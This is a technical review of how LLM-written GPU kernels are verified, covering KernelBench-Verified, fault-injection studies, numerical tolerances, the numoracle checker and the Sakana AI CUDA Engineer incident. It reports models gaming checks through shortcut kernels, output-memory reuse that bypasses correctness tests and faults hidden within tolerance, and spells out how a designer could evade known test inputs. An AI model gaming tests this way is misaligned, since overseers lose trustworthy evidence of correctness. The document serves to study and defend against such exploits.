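In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published KernelBench-Verified, which they built to catch such shortcuts. They tested seven models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash; Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6; and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model wrote five kernels per problem without feedback, and its fastest passing kernel counted as its result.

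A kernel now had to pass on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied separately by 3, 0.01, and −1. The models saw only the original input generator. Multiplying by −1 exposed the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut. The other multipliers exposed subtler errors. One of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. It was accurate to within 0.0001 on the original inputs, but its error reached 0.236 on the tripled ones.

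The second change was to the speed comparison. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication, which PyTorch can use for 32-bit numbers if the programmer turns on a format called TF32. The standard benchmark leaves TF32 off, so a generated program that merely calls NVIDIA's library with it on can look much faster than PyTorch, even though any PyTorch user could get the same speed with one line of code.

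With both changes, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. It was still the best of the seven models. In a geometric mean, a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast cancel out.

Most of the fall in speedup came from the fairer baseline. On chains of operations, using TF32 in the baseline reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs reduced it further to 0.85. The hidden inputs mattered more for single operations, where they lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 against the original baseline.

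Zhang and colleagues also counted the problems that each change affected. They counted a problem as affected by the baseline change if that change at least halved the speedup of one or more models, and as affected by the hidden inputs if at least one model's kernel passed the original inputs but failed the hidden ones.

| Change that affected the problem | Problems | Share of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairer baseline only | 53 | 21.2% |
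| Hidden inputs only | 29 | 11.6% |
| Both | 6 | 2.4% |
| Neither | 162 | 64.8% |

The standard test accepted at least one wrong kernel on 35 problems, or 14%. The models may still have been able to solve those problems, since GPT-5.5 had at least one kernel that passed even with the hidden inputs for 98.4% of all the problems. But the evaluation keeps the fastest kernel that passes, which favours wrong kernels that the test misses, because a kernel that skips work will usually run faster than one that does all of it.

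Testing on hidden inputs doesn't help when a task's correct output is the same for every input. Zhang and colleagues excluded three problems in which the operations always produce zero. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros immediately, with speedups of 34 to 235 times. These programs are correct for every input, so they could even be proved equivalent to the reference, but they don't show how well the model writes kernels.

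### What survived the hidden tests

After both changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read each kernel's code and look for cheating. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers reviewed these by hand and judged four to be hacks and two to be legitimate. The legitimate two had fixed sizes written into their loops, which is a normal way to make GPU code faster when the size is known.

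One of the four, by Kimi K2.6, computes an average over a table of about a billion entries. It multiplies each entry by its row's label instead of its column's, but the numbers and labels are random, so the errors almost cancel in the average. Scaling the inputs or flipping their sign doesn't change that. A test in which the labels depended on the numbers could expose the error.

Another kernel, written by GPT-5.5, multiplies a long row of numbers together and records the product at every step. It stops once the product is so small that it rounds to zero, which happens within about 150 of the 32,768 steps. The remaining outputs are already zero. This looks milder than Zhang and colleagues' label suggests, because zero times any finite number is zero, so the kernel goes wrong only if an infinity or an invalid value appears later in the row. Of the last two hacks, one replaced a calculated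 scaling factor with a constant that is usually right, and the other replaced a random starting state with zeros.

The count of four wrong kernels is probably too low. Claude alone flagged another eight, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications whose outputs happened to stay within tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly for how they handled invalid values and other rare cases. Both judges could also have missed errors in the 405 kernels that neither flagged.

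Zhang and colleagues removed the input generator and the exact dimensions from the prompts that had produced the four hacks, then had the models try again. None of the new kernels contained the earlier shortcut. This suggests that knowledge of the test helped produce the hacks, but there were only four cases, and a second attempt with the original prompt might also have avoided the shortcut. Removing the dimensions also rules out some legitimate optimizations. One of the two legitimate kernels was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch because its loop had a fixed length of 64, and a model can't write that loop without knowing the length.

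### Measuring the test with injected faults

Zhang and colleagues could count the wrong kernels that their new inputs caught, but not the ones that still passed. *Measuring the Checker* (Du et al., September 2026) avoids this problem by creating wrong kernels on purpose. Software engineers have used this method, called mutation analysis, since the 1970s to judge how good a set of tests is.

Du and colleagues began with kernels that a language model had written for 188 KernelBench problems. An automatic check had compared these kernels with the reference. They then applied about 120 rules, each of which makes one small change, such as turning a plus sign into a minus sign or stopping a loop one step early. This produced 10,303 altered versions, of which 1,594 did not compile and 456 were duplicates or the same as the original.

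Some of the other changes may have been harmless, so Du and colleagues counted a fault only if they had a witness, a specific input on which the correct kernel passes and the altered one fails. They found witnesses for 7,384 faults. The standard test, which uses five random inputs, missed 1,248 of these, or 16.9%. It missed less than about 10% on half of the problems, but between 40 and 73% on the worst.

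| Kind of fault | Faults with a witness | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | A plus sign becomes a minus sign |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | The kernel mixes up rows and columns |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | The kernel adds nothing up and keeps only the last term |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | A loop leaves out the last row |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% | Threads no longer wait for each other |
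| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | The kernel stores its results with fewer digits |

Arithmetic faults are easy to catch because they usually spoil the result on any input. Boundary faults often appear only with particular input shapes. For example, a kernel that skips leftover rows still passes if its blocks divide the table evenly, as they usually do with the benchmark's dimensions. Synchronization faults appear only when one thread reads a number before another has finished writing it, which rarely happens in small, regular workloads. Precision faults mostly go undetected because the tolerance allows errors of their size.

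Testing a whole network can miss more faults than testing smaller problems. Du and colleagues injected faults into 48 complete networks, and 43.0% of the distinct faults survived the standard inputs, against 25.7% for the smaller problems. These figures include faults without a witness, some of which may be harmless, and the search for witnesses was less thorough for the networks. About 90% of the faults survived in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, but only 11% in ResNet-18, which frequently rescales its intermediate values. Engineers with a full set of generated kernels would do well to test each one separately before testing them together.

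### Scoring the improved tests

On the same collection of faults, a combined set of 8,215 from small problems and whole networks, Du and colleagues found that KernelBench-Verified caught 8.5 percentage points more than the standard test. Its hidden inputs contributed 4.0 points, and its tighter tolerance contributed 4.5.

The second figure depends on the standard tolerance, and the sources disagree about what that is. KernelBench-Verified uses 10⁻³. Du and colleagues compare this with a default of 10⁻², and *The FM Agent* (2025), a paper on an AI agent that also attempted KernelBench, gives the same default. Zhang and colleagues, however, call 10⁻⁴ the default and explain why they loosened it. The benchmark's settings may have changed between versions. Anyone already using 10⁻⁴ would not gain 4.5 points by switching to 10⁻³.

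The hidden inputs add little partly because their shape never changes. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed to avoid penalising kernels that use known dimensions to run faster, so the test can't detect a kernel that fails on leftover rows. This is acceptable if engineers run the kernel only on the dimensions they tested, but someone has to enforce that limit.

Kernels can also be tested on harsher random inputs. Sarkar (2026) proposed fuzzing, or testing a program on a wide range of generated inputs, in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. His test caught all nine faulty kernels in a collection of 24 and accepted the 15 correct ones. When Du and colleagues rebuilt the method from his paper, it caught 86.2% of the faults in their own test set but rejected correct kernels 107 times.

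Such false alarms can occur because two correct kernels may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the rounding errors can be large relative to the total, so the difference can exceed the tolerance. The 107 rejections may not be entirely fair to Sarkar, who had not released any code and who used his own tolerances and a more precise reference. Du and colleagues admit that they first made a similar mistake with KernelBench-Verified, guessing input sizes that were far too large and getting false rejections that the real test does not cause.

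Choosing the inputs carefully worked better than adding more. Du and colleagues caught 98.0% of the faults in the original collection with two inputs per problem, an ordinary random one and one chosen for its ability to expose faults. For example, the chosen input might have one very large value in the last position, so that a kernel that skips this position gives an obviously wrong sum. Ordinary random inputs are still necessary because a kernel that reads the wrong position in a table of mostly zeros often reads another zero, so the fault can go unnoticed.

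The 98.0% is somewhat inflated because Du and colleagues chose the inputs using the same faults they then counted. When they chose inputs using half the faults and tested them on the other half, two inputs caught 94.8%, which is the better estimate for new faults of the same kinds. Five chosen inputs caught 100% of the faults in the full collection but only 96.6% of those in the held-out half.

### Mistakes and deliberate faults

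These detection rates depend on the mix of faults. Arithmetic faults make up about 45% of the collection and are the easiest to catch. If a designer's mistakes were spread evenly across the six kinds, the standard test would miss about 28% instead of 16.9%. Du and colleagues also applied their rules to fairly simple kernels, so the collection leaves out mistakes that arise only in highly optimised code or from several changes at once.

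To check how realistic the faults are, they had a language model write 60 optimised kernels. Three were wrong. One of these did not compile, and the other two had errors similar to kinds already in the collection. Two examples are too few to show that the collection has a realistic mix of faults.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* examined 2,638 kernels that another system had recorded as successful and found that 62.1% broke at least one of its stricter rules. Using only checks that do not depend on a tolerance, it counted 39.5% as broken. Most of those had turned an infinity or a "not a number" value, such as the result of 0/0, into an ordinary number. Without the rule against this, the share falls to 8.7%. Whether the kernels this excludes are wrong depends on whether the specification requires them to pass such values on. These percentages are shares of accepted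 kernels, so they are not directly comparable with the 16.9% of injected faults that the standard test missed.

The average miss rate doesn't apply to a designer that deliberately chooses faults that the tests miss. Two chosen inputs with a 98.0% detection rate still miss about 150 of the 7,384 known faults, and the designer needs only one. It may not have to search for one, because Du and colleagues published their rules with notes on why particular faults escape and which inputs expose them. When they gave a language model the list of fault types and a guide to safe input sizes, its tests caught 61.0% of 1,154 faults that the standard inputs had missed. A model told only that the tests might miss subtle bugs caught 42.9%. The better-informed model also had more attempts, which may explain some of the difference, but a designer could use the same list to decide which faults to include.

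The four input sets in KernelBench-Verified are also public, and a designer that knows them can easily pass the ReLU task without implementing ReLU. Three of the sets contain only positive numbers (the original inputs and the same inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01), and the fourth, which multiplies the originals by −1, contains only negative numbers. A kernel could therefore check only the first number and return the whole table unchanged if it is positive, or all zeros if it is negative. This kernel would pass all four tests but fail on almost any table that mixes positive and negative numbers.

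Zhang and colleagues recognise that designers could anticipate the fixed test inputs. They suggest that a language model could read each finished kernel, work out what it assumes about its inputs, and write tests that break those assumptions. For the one-number ReLU, a table with mixed signs would be enough. The designer must submit its kernel before anyone chooses the inputs, just as a circuit is frozen before its hardware properties are written, and must not learn which test it failed. Even then, the designer could hide a rare trigger in complicated code, where the language model might overlook it.

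## Numerical tolerance and the errors it lets through

The tests in the previous section accept a kernel if its output is within a tolerance of the reference. They cannot require an exact match, because two correct kernels often differ in the last few digits. But any error within the tolerance also passes, whether it comes from rounding, carelessness or intent.

### Why correct kernels disagree

A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets their scale. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps eight such digits, so just above 256 it can hold only the even whole numbers. Adding 256, 1 and 1 in bf16 can therefore give two different answers:

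(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first line, 257 does not fit, so the hardware rounds it to 256, and the second 1 is lost in the same way. In the second line, the hardware adds the two 1s first, so nothing is lost. Most kernels add in the 32-bit format fp32, which keeps 24 binary digits, so the same thing happens at 16,777,216.

GPU kernels rarely add from left to right. They divide a long sum among many threads and then combine the partial sums, so the block size affects the order of addition. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that kernels also change their strategy with the size of the input. The same request to a language model can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other requests the GPU processes with it.

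The hardware also introduces numerical differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's matrix units cut off extra digits instead of rounding them, and that the details are undocumented and vary between GPU generations. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that NVIDIA does not guarantee identical bits across architectures for any routine in cuDNN, its neural network library. A test for identical bits would reject many kernels just because they divide their matrices into different blocks.

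### The blind band

The usual test accepts an output o if

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|

where r is the reference output. The relative part, rtol × |r|, grows with the output because rounding errors do. The absolute part, atol, is there because the relative part allows no error at all when r is 0.

KernelBench uses the same number for both parts of its tolerance. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) quotes its code, which sets the number to 0.0001 for 32-bit outputs and 0.01 for 16-bit outputs. This difference largely explains why other papers disagree about the default. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes 0.01 as the original setting and 0.0001 as a later, stricter one for 32-bit numbers.

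Dividing the rule by |r| gives the largest relative error that passes:

atol / |r| + rtol

With both tolerances at 0.01, an output of 1 may be off by 2%, and an output of 0.001 by 1,001%. A kernel can return zero and pass whenever the correct output is below about 0.0101, because the permitted error is then more than 100%.

Softmax can produce outputs that small because each row adds up to 1. One KernelBench problem has rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The absolute tolerance of 0.01 is about 4,000 times that average. Du and colleagues confirm that a kernel returning only zeros passes every trial.

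The problem grows with row length. The test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials average about 1.72 and never exceed 2.72. In a row of d numbers, the largest output is therefore about 1.58/d, and an all-zero answer passes once d exceeds roughly 157. The stricter tolerance of 0.0001 raises this limit to about 16,000, still far below 393,216.

Agarwal and colleagues found that an output of all zeros passes on four of the first 60 KernelBench problems at the 16-bit tolerance and on two at the 32-bit tolerance. Two incorrect kernels in their own experiments had passed because the tolerance was so loose. One applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The team treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to run 283 times faster, which the team investigated because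 no GPU could move the data that fast. The language model had no reward to pursue in these experiments, so the kernels may well have been ordinary mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring errors relative to the size of the whole output. One of their checks divides the overall size of the difference by the overall size of the reference, and another divides the largest difference by the largest reference value. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote and whether softmax rows sum to 1.

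The last two checks matter because relative measures also miss some errors. Suppose one entry in a row of 393,216 is 0.9 and the others share the remaining 0.1. A kernel that replaces all the others with zeros has an overall error of about 0.02%, far below the 2% limit, but its row adds up to 0.9 instead of 1.

### When correct kernels fail

The same rule can reject a correct kernel when large numbers cancel. In bf16, (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0, while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1. If the reference returns 1, the rule with both tolerances at 0.01 allows an error of 0.02, so a kernel that adds in the other order fails with an error of 1. This happens because rounding error depends on the size of the numbers being summed, while the tolerance depends only on the size of the reference output.

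Du and colleagues measured how large inputs can get before a correct kernel fails the tolerance check, using sums of 4,096 terms in 32-bit arithmetic. When the inputs mixed positive and negative values, scaling them by 300 made a correct kernel fail. Inputs of a single sign could be far larger without causing a failure, because the output grew too, and the tolerance grew with it. Testers who want to expose more faults with extreme inputs therefore have to keep mixed-sign inputs below this limit or choose inputs that do not cancel.

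Sometimes the reference is less accurate than the kernel being tested. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example from RMSNorm, an operation that rescales a row of numbers by their typical size. For one element, a kernel from the open-source library Liger returned 0.00146484. The 64-bit answer was 0.00146491, but PyTorch's bf16 reference gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. PyTorch's comparison function, with its default tolerances, rejected the Liger kernel because its output differed too much from the less accurate reference.

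Du and colleagues found that the 32-bit references for two of KernelBench's whole networks fail the benchmark's tolerance when compared with the same programs run in 64 bits. Scores on these two problems are therefore essentially noise. One of the networks produces outputs as large as 10^20.

Using a 64-bit reference, as Sarkar does, removes the reference's own rounding from the comparison, but engineers still need to know how much rounding error to expect from a correct low-precision kernel. Shi emulated correct bf16 versions of the RMSNorm gradient with different orders of addition. To match PyTorch, these versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs, but 0.125 on rows whose values were close to zero. A fixed tolerance between the two rejects correct kernels on the near-zero rows, while 0.125 is 20 times too loose for ordinary inputs.

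### Cheaper number formats

A designer can use the tolerance to make a kernel faster by converting 32-bit numbers to a 16-bit format, doing the work there, and converting the result back. The kernel then moves half as much data and can use faster arithmetic units. Storing a number in the 16-bit format fp16 changes it by at most one part in 2,048, or 0.05%, which is well within a 1% tolerance. Du and colleagues inserted this fault into kernels 183 times, and the standard test missed it 169 times.

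Rounding to fp16 can produce an error larger than the 0.0001 tolerance allows, but only for outputs larger than about 0.26 in magnitude. The rounding error for an output r is at most 0.00049 × |r|, while the rule allows 0.0001 + 0.0001 × |r|.

Benchmark designers disagree about whether lowering numerical precision is cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with hardware limits, rejects kernels that compute in fp16 when the task calls for fp32. *CuTeGen* (2026), which presents a rival kernel-writing agent, criticises an earlier system for lowering the precision in many of its faster kernels. But KernelBench-Verified uses TF32 in its own baseline, even though TF32 also discards digits before multiplying.

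A lower-precision format is clearly legitimate if it loses nothing. AlphaEvolve's encryption kernel could use bf16 without loss because its data consisted of whole numbers up to 255. Such a format is also legitimate if the kernel's users have accepted the loss, as they often do when they run a trained model.

In training, the same rounding loss can prevent a weight-update kernel from changing the weights. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so if a training step adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. After 1,000 such steps the weight should be 2, but it is still 1. Each step is wrong by only 0.1% and would pass a test with a 1% tolerance. Developers commonly avoid this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights while doing most other calculations in 16 bits, as described in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025).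 A designer that replaced the master copy with a bf16 one would break the training even though each step stayed close to its reference.

Neither the tolerance nor an ordinary PyTorch reference with 32-bit inputs and outputs establishes whether the intermediate steps may use lower precision. The specification has to state the number format of each stored value and each sum. Otherwise, a designer that saves time by lowering precision has not clearly broken any rule.

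### Deriving the tolerance from the computation

Shi's tool numoracle, published in October 2026, starts from such a specification. The tester writes the reference program and adds a "precision plan", which specifies the format of every stored intermediate result and output, the format in which each sum accumulates, and the accuracy of functions such as the exponential. The kernel's designer chooses the order of addition and the division into blocks. A kernel that stores its partial sums in bf16 when the plan specifies fp32 rounds more than the plan allows, so it no longer counts as correct.

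numoracle runs the reference in 64-bit arithmetic on the same inputs as the kernel. Alongside each value, it calculates how far the roundings in the plan could have moved it. Each output element therefore gets its own acceptance region, which is wide where large numbers cancel and narrow elsewhere.

For a sum of n products x_i y_i, the classical worst-case bound on the error is approximately

n × u × Σ|x_i y_i|

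where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. The sum of absolute values takes care of cancellation. For 256 + 1 − 256 it is 513, although the result is only 1.

This bound assumes that every rounding pushes the result in the same direction. If upward and downward errors are equally likely, most of them cancel, much as heads and tails do in a long series of coin tosses. The likely error then grows with √n:

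λ × √n × u × Σ|x_i y_i|

The safety factor λ keeps the chance of a false alarm low. It is about 7.7 for a kernel with a million outputs and a permitted false-alarm chance of one in a million per call. For 4,096 terms, √n is 64, so the second bound is about one-eighth of the first. For very short sums the worst-case bound is smaller, and numoracle uses whichever bound is smaller.

Errors cancel in this way only if they come from separate roundings. Shi gives the example of multiplying 4,096 ones by a number that bf16 cannot hold exactly. The program rounds that number once, by 1/512, and the same error enters all 4,096 products, so their sum is off by exactly 8. A formula that treated the errors as independent would allow an error of only 1.42 and reject a correct kernel. Because numoracle tracks where each error came from, it allows 17.1.

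numoracle also checks the final rounding. Near 1.99, the neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 1.9844 and 1.9922. If the exact value is 1.99, a correct kernel should store 1.9922, the closer of the two, but a faulty kernel that truncates instead of rounding stores 1.9844. A general tolerance of one part in 256 would accept that error of 0.0056. numoracle computes which stored values correct rounding could have produced and rejects the others.

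### How well numoracle works

Shi tested numoracle on 13 operations from the open-source libraries Liger, Unsloth and vLLM, using two generations of NVIDIA GPU. On each GPU, it accepted all 3,960 runs of correct kernels and all 30,000 runs of variants with harmless changes, such as a different block size. Shi then introduced faults into the kernels and counted a fault as caught only if numoracle rejected the faulty kernel and accepted the correct one on the same input.

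One of the four fixed rules in the comparison came from AMD's library aiter, whose developers had proposed a formula that derives the tolerance from the number format and the length of the sum. The last column below covers normalization kernels on rows whose values or variation are close to zero.

| Check | Faults caught, of 124 | Correct runs rejected, ordinary inputs | Correct runs rejected, near-zero rows |
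|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 | 0% | 0% |
| aiter formula | 83 | 18% | 0% |
| The libraries' own tolerances | 77 | 8% | 15% |
| Both tolerances at 0.01 | 76 | 6% | 24% |
| PyTorch's defaults | 59 | 34% | 47% |

PyTorch's default tolerances caught few faults, partly because they rejected every correct vLLM run and so could not distinguish a faulty vLLM kernel from a sound one.

Shi tried 400 ways of fitting fixed tolerances to correct runs of the Liger kernels, but none that kept false alarms to 1% in every group of inputs caught more than 31 of the 53 main Liger faults. numoracle caught 50. A tolerance chosen with full knowledge of the faults caught 52, but it rejected 70% of correct runs on the near-zero rows.

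The 124 faults are artificial, so Shi also replayed historical ones. vLLM once had a kernel that read from the wrong place in memory and corrupted its outputs, but the library's test allowed an absolute and relative error of 0.5. numoracle rejected the faulty kernel in all 120 runs. It also rejected the repaired version in 83 of 90 runs on one arrangement of inputs, because that version contained a second error, which vLLM's developers fixed later.

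The tool took 5 to 14 milliseconds to check the Liger outputs on the newer GPU, typically about 80 times as long as the kernel took to run. That is easily fast enough for an agent that tries hundreds of candidates in a night. Writing an accurate precision plan is the harder part for engineers. One of Shi's early plans listed a bf16 multiplication as fp32, and numoracle rejected correct kernels until he fixed the plan.

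### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Shi proves that numoracle rarely rejects a correct kernel, and calls this property soundness. Soundness usually means that no wrong kernel passes, which matters more when the designer might be hiding something. numoracle does not guarantee this, because it checks only the outputs it is given. A ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged would pass if the test inputs contained no negative numbers.

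The proof also assumes that each rounding error averages zero, given the errors before it. Hardware that rounds up or down at random can meet this condition by design, and *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) uses the condition to derive the same √n growth. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, and on regular inputs, such as a table of identical values, its errors can all have the same sign. numoracle has a stricter mode that uses worst-case bounds instead, but it missed some faults that the normal mode caught.

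Engineers also have to trust numoracle's description of the GPU. Shi measured how accurately each chip computes its functions and adds up products, but these measurements cannot rule out larger errors. One stress test on the older GPU produced errors almost twice the bound in an earlier version of numoracle, so Shi widened the bound. numoracle also depends on its own 64-bit calculations being accurate enough. Shi tested their accuracy against 100-digit arithmetic but did not prove it.

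When a value might exceed the largest number its format can hold, numoracle returns "inconclusive". This happened in 634 of 17,016 calls with deliberately unusual inputs, all of them for operations in fp16. A designer can make an equivalence checker time out by making its circuit hard to analyse. But numoracle derives its bounds on values from the reference, the plan and the inputs, so a designer that controls none of these cannot easily cause an inconclusive result.

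A designer that wrote the plan could legalise its own shortcuts, because every lower-precision step in it widens the acceptance region.

People already tend to widen ordinary tolerances. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries for changes to their tests, checked a sample by hand, and estimated about 2.5 loosenings for every tightening. Many may have been justified, because strict tolerances do reject correct kernels. But loosening a tolerance stops the false alarm whether or not anyone finds its cause, and it lets larger errors through on all the other inputs. If an AI agent maintains the tests along with the kernels, engineers should review a loosened tolerance as carefully as a change to the kernel itself.

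### The choice that remains

Even a perfect version of numoracle would leave the designer some choice. Shi states the limit as a proposition: if a check accepts every output a correct kernel could produce, it also accepts a faulty kernel whenever that kernel produces one of those outputs. No tolerance can fix this, so engineers would have to use other inputs, look at intermediate results, or prescribe the exact order of operations.

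Whether numoracle detected one of the faults depended on the input. Normalization kernels add a tiny constant to the mean square of a row before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. Putting this constant in the wrong place changes an ordinary output by about one part in a million, much less than the rounding error of a 16-bit format, and numoracle missed it. On rows close to zero, the same mistake changes the output by orders of magnitude, and numoracle detected it every time.

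A designer could deliberately bias a calculation while staying within tolerance on every input. Suppose a million outputs each have two acceptable bf16 values. One kernel might return the larger and smaller values about equally often, while another always returns the larger. A check that tests each element separately would accept both kernels.

Engineers could check whether errors favor one direction over many runs, since random errors would average out. However, Shi found such bias in correct kernels too. An Unsloth kernel deviated in the same direction in every run, and normalization kernels did so in 56 to 64% of runs, where symmetric errors would give 50%. A test for bias would therefore need its own tolerance. It might still be useful, because two faulty vLLM kernels that passed numoracle deviated toward zero in at least 95% of their runs.

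### From one kernel to a whole model

Small numerical differences usually don't change the text a trained language model writes. At each step the model scores every possible next token (a word or part of one), and a change in the last few digits rarely alters which score is highest. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, such a change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites earlier measurements in which this happened across different batch sizes and GPUs, even though the model always chose the highest-scoring token.

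*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical upper limit on how much errors grow from layer to layer. A layer that adds its result to its input multiplies an incoming error by at most 1 + ρ, where ρ measures how strongly the layer reacts to small changes. If ρ were 0.1 in each of 50 such layers, an error could grow up to 117 times, though real errors may grow far less or even shrink. When Du and colleagues injected faults into whole networks, faults in the first half went undetected 44 to 49% of the time, compared with 39% for faults in the last quarter. This suggests that later layers often hide an early error.

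Training is more sensitive, because an error can change the weights and so affect later steps. Qiu and Yao studied a small GPT-2 model whose training repeatedly collapsed after several thousand steps when it used a bf16 version of FlashAttention. They traced the failure to the attention kernel in a single layer. Its rounding errors were mostly positive and pushed the weights in similar directions at each step, so the errors added up instead of cancelling. Computing that kernel's output in 32 bits was enough to keep training stable.

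In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that was harder to notice. They trained a model with 450 million parameters on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3, a widely trusted kernel. Training looked healthy for the first half. Then the gradients, which determine how each weight should change, grew a thousandfold. Nothing crashed and no invalid values appeared, but the final model's loss was 0.2 nats higher than that of an identical model trained with 32-bit attention. At that loss, the FlashAttention-3 model gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average.

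Part of the cause was a known error in the forward calculation, and fixing it stopped the explosion. But the gradients for the queries, one of the inputs to attention, still had errors larger than the gradients themselves. Attention scores each query against a set of keys. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores does not change the softmax, so the gradients of those scores must add up to zero. Rounding them to bf16 can make the sum nonzero.

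Chen and colleagues give an example with four keys, whose score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0, which add up to zero. bf16 rounds the first to 1, an error of less than 0.3%, and the total becomes −3/1024. The kernel then multiplies each gradient by its key and adds the results. If all four keys have the value 65,536 in one coordinate, the answer for that coordinate should be 0, but the kernel returns −24 after the usual scaling by 1/8.

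Developers normally test such kernels on random inputs, whose keys are small and vary in sign, so the error stays small too. The large keys appeared only late in training, and the faulty gradients had helped produce them. Chen and colleagues fixed the kernel by restoring the zero sum after rounding. This made each training step 4.7% slower and brought the loss back to the level of 32-bit attention.

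A tool like numoracle would probably not have flagged the original rounding step. If the precision plan stores the score gradients in bf16, a correct kernel may return −24, so the acceptance region has to include it. The mistake was in the choice of format, so every kernel that followed the plan would have contained it.

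## How generated kernels have exploited evaluation harnesses

Better inputs and tighter tolerances help only if the evaluation harness compares the kernel's output with the reference. A generated kernel comes with a program that launches it, and a harness may run that program in the same process as the code that checks the answers and measures the time. The program can then interfere with the check. In February 2025, an AI company had to correct its headline result because of exploits of this kind.

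### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, had announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to translate PyTorch operations into kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. An evolutionary search then combined and refined the best kernels. In *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Halfacree (2025) reported the company's claim that common operations ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch. Whole networks gained much less. EfficientNetB2, an image-recognition network, ran 1.24 times as fast.

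Before the announcement, Sakana AI had thrown out some early results because kernels had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Outside readers later tested the published kernels and found more problems. The company's statement, copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, credits a reader, @main_horse. The system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, called these kernels "bogus".

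The company apologised in the same statement, which Halfacree added to his report on 24 February. It had closed many of the loopholes and was revising its paper, but it admitted that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* reports that the company's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real gain in preliminary results was "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That presumably means 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch.

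A kernel can pass a correctness check without computing anything if its output memory still holds the reference's answer. Suppose the harness runs the reference first, then releases the GPU memory that holds its answer. PyTorch reuses released memory to save time, so a kernel that allocates space for its output may receive the same block with the old answer still in it. If the kernel writes nothing, the harness compares the reference's answer with itself. A kernel that skips its work by mistake would also pass, and a search for speed would keep it because it runs very fast.

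Some large speedups are genuine. Sakana AI claimed a speedup of about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. This multiplication scales each row of the other matrix by one number, but KernelBench's reference builds the whole diagonal matrix and performs an ordinary matrix multiplication. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model called CUDA-L1, which wrote a kernel that scaled the rows directly and ran 64 times as fast as the reference, with the same result. Sakana AI's claim for this operation may therefore have been genuine.

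In September 2025, Sakana AI published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Its researchers ran their agent on 200 KernelBench tasks and found kernels that passed the benchmark's check with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. In response, they built robust-kbench, a benchmark that varies the test conditions and also covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes how each weight should change. Language models review kernels before the hardware tests, and Sakana AI reports that these reviewers classify incorrect kernels accurately.

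The original archive of about 30,000 kernels was still useful when handled carefully. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared a newer agent with the archive on 59 problems. For each problem, reviewers started with the fastest kernel the archive listed as correct. If that kernel gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and tried the next fastest.

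### Why more tests do not help

A weak test still provides some evidence. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged gave the right answer on the test inputs, and a negative number was enough to show that it was wrong. When a kernel controls the test's result, a pass doesn't show that its output was right on any input.

In Aksu's formula, a pass multiplies the odds that a kernel is correct by β/α, where β is the check's chance of accepting a correct kernel and α is its chance of accepting a wrong one. A kernel that can force a pass gets one whether its output is right or wrong, so β and α are both 1 and the pass doesn't change the odds.

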